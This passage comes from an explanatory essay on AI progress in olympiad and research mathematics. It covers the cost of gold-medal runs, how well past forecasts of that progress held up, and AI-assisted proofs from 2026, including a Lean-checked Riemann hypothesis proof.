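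Other developers found that the software around a model can matter as much as a new model. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 on the 2026 paper with its developer's own coding software and 32.0 with AutoFyn, which took it from below the silver cut-off to above the gold one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had less room to improve, gained only 2 points. But none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts with either software, so better software could not fully make up for a weaker model.

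### What a gold-standard score costs

NVIDIA's contest run used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,785 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $24,000. The submitted proofs were ready after 1,464 chip-hours. The system spent much of the remaining time finishing rounds in which it had already found a good proof. Problem 1, for example, took 12 chip-hours to solve and 459 to finish.

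Cline's test was far cheaper. Each model received the problem and a tool for submitting its answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled any differences between their marks.

| Model | Score, of 42 | Problems with full marks | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | $17.20 |
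| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 1 | $0.23 |

These prices understate what a user would pay for the same score. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, but the price covers only the best run. A user with a new problem would have to pay for every attempt and then work out which one was right. The AIMO Prize is a fairer test of cheap models because its contests have open models answer unseen problems under tight limits on computation.

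The 12-cent gold is also doubtful because of the marking. DeepSeek V4 Flash fully solved three problems, worth 21 points, and needed 9 points of partial credit on the other three to reach 30. IMO graders are rarely that generous. They gave NVIDIA's system one point for each of its two failed proofs. At that rate, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored 24, enough for a silver medal.

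## Timing the rise and scoring the forecasts

Language models went from 6.9% on MATH to the olympiad's gold-medal standard in about four years and four months, and to full marks a year later. Most forecasters who gave numbers in 2021 and 2022 expected much slower progress. Some later forecasts came close, and a few related ones overestimated the pace.

The table counts from March 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH.

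| Date | Landmark | Months since March 2021 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 6.9% on MATH | 0 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| June 2022 | 50.3% on MATH, with a vote | 15 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 78.2% on MATH, with a reward model | 26 | Lightman and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 28 of 42 at the IMO, the silver-medal standard | 40 | Google DeepMind |
| September 2024 | 74.4% on the AIME, one attempt | 42 | OpenAI |
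| January 2025 | 97.3% on MATH, one attempt | 46 | DeepSeek-AI |
| July 2025 | 35 of 42 at the IMO, the gold-medal standard | 52 | Willison, Luong and Lockhart |
| March 2026 | 95.2% on the USAMO, by a public model | 60 | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| July 2026 | 42 of 42 at the IMO | 64 | Richard Chen, The Standard |

### Where to start and stop the clock

March 2021 is a sensible starting point for language models, because MATH gave them their first broad test on contest problems, but it is too late for machines in general. Programs were proving geometry theorems in the 1950s, about 70 years before gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu, who chose a much later start and counted about 15 months from GPT-4o's 12% on the AIME to the gold-standard score.

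The end date of the rise depends just as much on the milestone chosen. By January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was close to a perfect score on the MATH benchmark. The models that reached the IMO gold-medal standard in July 2025 were unreleased, and another year passed before a public model matched them on a new IMO paper.

The date when AI reached "human level" also depends on which humans we compare it with, and ranges from 2022 to 2026. On MATH, the student who disliked mathematics got 40%. Minerva passed that mark in June 2022 if we count its most common answer to each problem over 64 attempts, but it scored 33.6% with one attempt. The two best students got 90%, which DeepSeek-R1 had passed by January 2025. At the IMO, AI systems reached the silver cut-off in 2024, the gold cut-off in 2025, and the level of the few students with full marks in 2026.

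### A steady rise or a series of jumps

Almost all of the rise in published MATH scores up to June 2022 came from a single paper, which introduced Minerva.

Percentages exaggerate the contrast with later years, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. The ratio of right to wrong answers is a fairer scale. At 6.9% a model gets one answer right for about every 13 it gets wrong, and at 50.3% the ratio is 1 to 1. The GPT-4-based model of May 2023 scored 69.6% with a vote, or 2.3 to 1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% without one, or 36 to 1. The ratio thus rose about 14-fold in the first 15 months, 2.3-fold in the next 11 and 16-fold in the 20 after that. On this scale the later progress was as large as Minerva's, and the figures understate it because DeepSeek-R1's score didn't use a vote.

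The best AI total at the IMO rose from 28 to 35 to 42, equivalent to one more problem each year. These steady gains don't reflect an abrupt change in conditions between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 systems needed extra days and translated problems, and the 2025 systems needed neither.

Proof-writing by released models is the strongest candidate for a real jump. The best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5%, and a year later GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Even so, the score may have risen faster than the skill, because markers give little credit for an incomplete proof. A model can get better at each step for some time before its total changes much. Epoch AI saw Gemini Deep Think's 2025 results as realizing potential that models such as o3-mini already had that March.

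Alexander Wei of OpenAI proposed a different measure, the time top students need per problem. It is roughly 0.1 minutes on GSM8K, 1 minute on MATH, 10 minutes on the AIME and 100 minutes at the IMO. By this measure, progress sped up. MATH took nearly four years to go from publication to saturation, but models covered the last two tenfold steps in about 18 months, saturating the AIME by the end of 2025 and earning full marks at the IMO in July 2026.

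The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. In July 2025 the figure for o3 was about 20 minutes at a high success rate. If we assume nine months of further progress inside the laboratories, with the task length doubling every three months, we get 20 × 2³ = 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes a contestant has for each IMO problem. The trend fits the gold result well, but this calculation dates from after the event, when it was easier to choose assumptions that fit the result.

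### Forecasting scores on MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues made the first forecast. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising with model size as they had so far.

Their GPT-2 results are enough to reproduce this figure. The model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of 1.5 points for a 15-fold increase in size, or about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, which is about 26 tenfold increases:

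1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵.

Minerva passed 40% fifteen months later with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. The forecast was far from this result, but it was conditional on models improving through size alone. The paper presented the number as a reason to expect that progress would need new methods, and it was right about that. The trend for size alone also held up. The same line gives about 10% for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM scored 8.8% before extra mathematical training. The forecast did not cover how soon the new methods would come.

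In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on four AI benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. For MATH they expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

Steinhardt was surprised at the time that the forecasters expected so much by 2025. Wei, then his doctoral student, predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters had predicted, and was above 97% by 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress as much faster than the forecasts.

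The size of the 2022 miss depended partly on luck. Google published Minerva's result on June 30, the last day that counted for the forecast. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasts for 2023 and later would still have been far too low.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, made a similar one. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, which means Steinhardt had expected slightly more progress. The result was also within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters. It again depended on the rules, which excluded the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reached after training a reward model on MATH test problems. The rules also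 barred calculators, which ruled out the 84.3% that GPT-4 reached soon afterwards by running code.

### Forecasting a gold medal

On March 8, 2021, Metaculus opened a question about when an open-source AI would win IMO gold (*When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, 2021). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a series of median forecasts for an almost identically worded question that wasn't restricted to open-source AI.

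| Forecast made | Median year for gold | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

Every median date was too late, and the predicted wait was at least twice the actual one. The error shrank from 18 years to one, mostly in the first year. But a forecaster whose median in 2023 was 2028 could still have thought gold in 2025 quite possible, because a median is only the middle of a distribution.

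The best-known individual forecasts came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They bet what Christiano called one bit of epistemic credit rather than money.

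Christiano set out rules for settling the bet under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money site Manifold. The system had to exist before the exam and work within 4.5 hours a day. It could generate many candidate proofs and choose among them, but it had to submit a single proof for each problem. Partial credit did not count. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

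Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on one of those papers at under 4%, and none did. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case Problem 3 counted. Problem 3 therefore counted in 2024, when AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but failed Problem 3. In 2025 Problem 6 counted, and the gold-standard systems failed it.

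Christiano's reasoning was better than his 8% forecast. He thought the most likely route to gold was a theorem prover in a year with a low cut-off, helped by geometry problems and functional equations. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within one point of gold in much this way, though they took several days.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from a larger group of 169 people between June and October 2022, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the others were subject experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. For the result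 that AI later reached on MATH, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance and the experts 21.4%.

Doubts persisted until the week of the exam. The Manifold market stood at 69% after the silver result of July 2024 but had fallen to 45% by July 12, 2025, three days before the contest. It plausibly fell because little had happened in public to support the higher price. Epoch AI noted that nobody had heard much about AlphaProof since its silver, and released language models had done badly on the USAMO.

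In the same month, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. That forecast can't be scored cleanly because Google DeepMind announced a result for Gemini instead, although Harmonic's Aristotle, a similar kind of system, solved five problems. Epoch AI also gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver medal. Two solved five. Its clearest miss was giving a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution, since both gold-standard models solved Problem 3.

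### What a wrong forecast costs

Two common rules turn a probability and an outcome into a penalty. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and it happens, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² and the logarithmic penalty, in bits, is −log₂ p. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 1 bit on each question.

For the tournament's two groups, the Brier penalties are

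(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835,

and the logarithmic penalties are

−log₂ 0.023 ≈ 5.4 bits and −log₂ 0.086 ≈ 3.5 bits.

The Brier rule scores both groups as almost completely wrong. The logarithmic rule separates them more clearly because it depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the other group's.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Date | Probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
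|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.846 | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.706 | 2.6 bits |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.4 bits |
| Tournament experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.5 bits |
| Manifold market | July 12, 2025 | 45% | 0.303 | 1.2 bits |

If we treat their bounds as exact figures, Christiano's and Yudkowsky's scores differ by the one bit they had agreed on. The market's traders had three more years of news, so their smaller penalty doesn't show greater skill.

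A single outcome is also weak evidence about a forecaster. If gold had not come by 2025, the superforecasters would have beaten the experts by only about 0.1 bits (0.03 against 0.13). They would need about 20 such wins to make up for this loss of 1.9 bits. Someone who often gives 2.3% to events that don't happen can still score well despite an occasional surprise, and it takes many resolved questions to find out whether the surprises come too often.

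The tournament provides some of that wider evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across MATH, the IMO and two other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The four misses were not independent, because faster progress in language models than expected would have thrown off all four forecasts.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

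The forecasting record looks worse if we count only the famous misses. In 2023 the commentator Mikhail Samin bet on AI winning gold by 2027, which he considered more than 70% likely. Another essay is titled *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. People who bet on their own forecasts tend to hold strong views, so a few winners don't show that the information was available to everyone.

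Forecasts of an open-source gold were also good. In October 2024 the median on Metaculus was July 2026, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2025 to October 2028. By July 4, 2025, the estimate had moved to June 21, 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). NVIDIA's open-weight system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2026. If we count DeepSeekMath-V2's score on the 2025 olympiad problems, which were already public, the first open-source gold came in November 2025 and the forecasts were about eight months late.

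The largest set of accurate forecasts comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, with 421 respondents. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard final-answer problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The best score was 2.0% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% while the survey was still running. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%. They were too pessimistic about a cybersecurity benchmark, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

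The respondents were not typical of the public, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the rest.

Outside language models, forecasters sometimes expected too much progress, which a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain. One of the four benchmarks in the 2021 Hypermind contest tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading pictures, and progress on it was slower than predicted. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

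### Why so many forecasts were too slow

The 2022 miss probably had little to do with Hypermind's software, which got some of the blame because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that even without the limit, the actual score of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile of Lifland's forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast made in a tool with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

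The forecasters' distributions were too narrow given how little data they had. In mid-2021 the only published results on MATH came from a few versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-2 models had extra training on mathematics exercises, but the much larger GPT-3 models did not, and none of the results used a majority vote. The available trend therefore showed mainly the effect of model size. Christiano made a similar point about the IMO, where there was essentially no trend to extrapolate.

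The tournament offers a rough before-and-after test of this explanation. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts sharply in the later stage, after they had had more time to absorb the result. The experts had started higher, perhaps because they had already heard of Minerva. New methods therefore explain the early misses on MATH well, and forecasters allowed for further gains once one of those methods had produced a large one.

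That explanation is weaker for July 2025, when there were plenty of results to learn from. Outsiders lacked private information, so the market couldn't take account of OpenAI's result, which hardly anyone had seen. OpenAI had developed its techniques only recently, and its researcher Noam Brown said the result surprised many people within the company.

Forecasters could also have looked at other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The rise on MATH was almost the same, and someone who knew about LAMBADA in 2021 might have given it more than a few percent chance. But it is easy to pick the right comparison afterwards, and the image-classifier benchmark would have made a similar rise look less likely.

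Human difficulty also misled forecasters. Christiano first thought gold was well over five years away, then judged an earlier gold more likely after reading past problems and medal cut-offs. He later attributed his first reaction to overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. The same mistake probably affected Epoch AI's 5% estimate. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest on the paper, but in 2025 more than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share for a Problem 3 in ten years.

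Over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. Both rules do well on questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events, which made up much of the tournament. But on MATH in 2021, either rule would have predicted a score near 7% for the following June.

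## Testing what contest skill says about research mathematics

In September 2025, two months after the gold-standard results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper, at least not a correct and good one (quoted in Willison 2025). Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

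### How research differs from a contest

The people who set a contest problem know that it has a solution and that a strong student can find it in an hour or two with school methods. Researchers can't be sure that their question has an answer or that they can find it with known methods. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that existing methods may not be enough to answer a research question, and that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle some questions.

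The statement may also be false. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is that if a map built from polynomials stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open. Contestants who are asked to prove a statement never have to consider whether to look for a counterexample instead.

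Research also takes longer and gives less feedback. A wrong lemma can waste months of work built on it, and mathematicians often can't tell whether a partial result is progress. A method that settled one research question often fails on the next, whereas contest techniques work again on next year's problems. The published literature helps less than an archive of past exams, because papers contain errors and leave out failed attempts. Researchers still have to search it, since somebody may already have answered their question.

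All of this concerns solving a problem that someone has already stated. Liu divides research into six stages, and solving problems and checking solutions are only two of them. The others are finding questions worth asking, understanding why a proof works, explaining it and applying it.

### Two readings of the gold result

In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues, who built AlphaProof, wrote that contest problems "operate within a known fixed library of mathematical concepts", whereas research has to add new concepts, which they called theory building. They left open how an AI system could acquire a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful. Epoch AI had also been cautious, because it thought the 2025 exam showed better reliability more than any new ability.

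Kontorovich set out the opposing case in September 2025. If systems that struggled with arguments of 100 steps could soon handle 1,000 and then 10,000, moving from school mathematics to research might require only longer chains of reasoning. He compared this progression to chess ratings, placing elite school mathematics at about 2300 and the greatest mathematicians above 2800.

A system that cannot repair its own mistakes must get each step right about 99.3% of the time to have a 50% chance of completing 100 independent steps without an error. For 10,000 steps, it needs about 99.993%, an error rate 100 times lower. Kontorovich thought that longer reasoning would not be enough without formal proofs.

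The two sides disagreed about where new concepts come from. If a system can reach new concepts through enough ordinary reasoning, more of the same progress would eventually produce research. But if inventing concepts is a separate skill, we can learn almost nothing about it from olympiad scores.

### FrontierMath, First Proof and the Erdős problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is the research test most like a contest. Its problems are far harder than the AIME's, and the hardest tier is at research level, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. A model can get credit for an answer it has not proved, and the problem's writers have already made sure that an answer exists. The best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

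First Proof removed the first of these advantages. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research and asked for proofs. Old exam papers were of little use because the lemmas came from unfinished work, but mathematicians had still chosen the lemmas and stated them precisely. According to Liu, expert reviewers judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, had six accepted by a majority of its assessors. Ten lemmas are too few to rank the two systems.

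The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős vary much more in difficulty. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. Mathematicians generally regarded these problems as easy targets that few people had tried. Problem 728, for instance, was open but minor, and solvable with known methods.

Problem 397 turned out not to be open at all. It concerns the numbers C(2m, m), which count the ways to choose m objects from 2m, and asks whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of such numbers are equal, with every m different. One case is

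C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50).

The first two factors are 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right. Since C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49), the two sides are equal. The same pattern works for every whole number a from 2 upwards. With c = 8a² + 8a + 1,

C(2a, a) × C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c + 2, c + 1).

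To check this, we can use the fact that C(2m + 2, m + 1) is 2(2m + 1)/(m + 1) times C(2m, m). After cancelling, the claim becomes

2(2c + 1)/(c + 1) = (4a + 1)(4a + 3)/(2a + 1)²,

which is true for this choice of c. There are therefore infinitely many cases, and the answer to Erdős's question is no.

This is an olympiad argument, and the problem had appeared as Problem 3 on the first day of the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the IMO. So a research question can be a contest problem that nobody has recognized. Solving one is weak evidence of research ability, and if the old solution was in the model's training data, the model may have partly recalled it. When a list describes a problem as open, that means only that its editors know of no solution, so each AI result needs a literature search before it counts as new.

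A larger study gives a better idea of how often systems succeeded at that time. Aletheia went through 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones without help, about 0.6%. That rate depends heavily on which problems the study included, but it shows how much the reports of individual successes left out.

In May an internal OpenAI model settled a much harder Erdős question. The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and slower than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n above 1. The model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. According to Liu, many mathematicians think it belongs in a top journal because the method is so novel.

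### The results of autumn 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that together settled 372 problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, estimated that if the results held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in one day than in the previous three decades. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even good approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems and settled about 9% of them.

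Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that such differences never grow much faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of a million.

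People guided this work closely. *Quanta Magazine* describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the summary in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's own account, he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

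The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
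4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The last point addresses the worry that Lean itself could accept a false proof. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean's kernel had allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. He also observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

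On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, are different. The question is an algebraic version of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It can be reduced to comparing two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two also differ only in their signs on larger grids, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant and nobody had found one for the permanent.

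Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains the result. Anthropic's paper shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid by additions and multiplications takes at least about

2^((log n)^(4/3))

operations, up to a constant in the exponent. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n × (log n)^(1/3), the bound overtakes nᵏ once (log n)^(1/3) is larger than k. If we ignore the constant, it passes n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could be far higher than the bound.

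OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Both came with Lean versions. He doesn't say how much people guided either proof.

**Quantum Yang–Mills theory** describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). Five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence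 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

**The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.** If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, 6 can be factored both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Class groups measure how badly unique factorization fails in such number systems, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case on December 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

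There were also disputes over credit for earlier results. Liu reports that when OpenAI announced ten advances in August, researchers raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. Such disputes affect how we judge the results as well as who deserves credit, because a system that completes someone else's nearly finished argument has done less than one that starts from the published literature.

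### How long the gap lasted

The table counts from the gold-standard results of July 2025. The dates are from Liu.

| Date | Months later | Research result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6 | Several minor Erdős problems | Lean |
| February 2026 | 7 | Five or six of ten First Proof lemmas | Experts |
| May 2026 | 10 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Nine mathematicians |
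| October 2026 | 15 | 372 families of results | Lean, for some |
| November 2026 | 16 | Riemann hypothesis | Lean and several independent checkers |

The gap was ten months if the standard is a result fit for a top journal, and sixteen months if it is the most famous problem in the subject.

Several differences between contests and research stopped being obstacles in that time. AI systems disproved statements that many people had expected to be true, so they no longer depend on an examiner's assurance that a statement is true. They produced arguments thousands of times longer than any contest proof, and they found methods that surprised specialists. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, described the central construction in OpenAI's proof as completely new and bizarre.

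People still choose most of the problems. All the results in the table answer questions that people had posed, some of them over a century ago, so the results don't show whether a system would have thought to ask about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

There is less evidence on theory building. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that a first look at Alpöge's proof suggested that it uses the full power of modern work in number theory and geometry. The proof may also contain new concepts, but mathematicians will first have to extract them from the code. Liu describes one agent system, Pharos, that created a framework to unify two problems, so at least some theory building is possible for AI.

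Tao (2026) had warned in September that an AI solution could even hold a field back. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Engineers and weather forecasters already have methods that work, so the answer matters less to them than the techniques mathematicians would develop while solving it. A proof that nobody learns from could remove the reason to work on the problem without producing those techniques.

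Exposition is the clearest weakness. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. More effort may fix part of this, since Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recounts that Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of that paper and got one. The written proof also needs its own check, because a Lean proof may not match it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI published for a Navier–Stokes result in September doesn't correspond to the written argument beside it.

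Reliability on ordinary research tasks is still well below contest level. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the 2026 USAMO, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof when Liu's group asked it a question about algebraic groups. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on the 2026 IMO in Cline's test, but gave an incomplete answer to a combinatorics question even at its strongest setting. Both models solved these problems when run inside Rethlas, a program that has one copy of the model write a proof and a fresh copy referee it. Liu helped develop Rethlas and chose the examples, so the examples don't measure how often the models fail, but they do show that a model with a nearly perfect contest score can still fail on a working mathematician's question.

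Proof checking is also uneven. In one of Liu's cases, three leading models reviewed a number theory proof over 12 rounds and missed an error that a specialized checking program found. The same program found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Within days of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14.

P versus NP is also still open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed this problem needs techniques AI won't find on its own. In December, he repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon. His judgement of the problem should be taken seriously, but he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within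 five years.

### Did olympiad gold predict the research results?

The gold-standard results led few people to expect what followed. In January 2026 a forecaster gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem on that year's IMO, but only a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored both forecasts in August. The first had clearly come true, and the second had come true "in spirit", with some doubt about whether AI could write the paper in addition to finding the proof. Gasarch thought in January that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

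Kontorovich's extrapolation from contests to research looks much better in hindsight, but that doesn't show that contest skill caused the research results. Larger models, more reinforcement learning and better checking could have improved both. OpenAI's description of its 2025 methods as general-purpose fits this explanation. The unit distance result also came two months before any system earned full marks at an IMO, but this is weak evidence because the contest is annual and the same model might have earned full marks in May if there had been an exam then.

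Contest scores can still help predict research skill even if the two are linked only because general improvement in AI raises both. The predictions would fail if developers began to train specifically for contests, because scores would then rise without that general improvement.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to test many models on contests, on unpublished research lemmas and on a broad measure of general ability. Suppose the contest and research scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and no other connection. They will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. The partial correlation removes the shared part:

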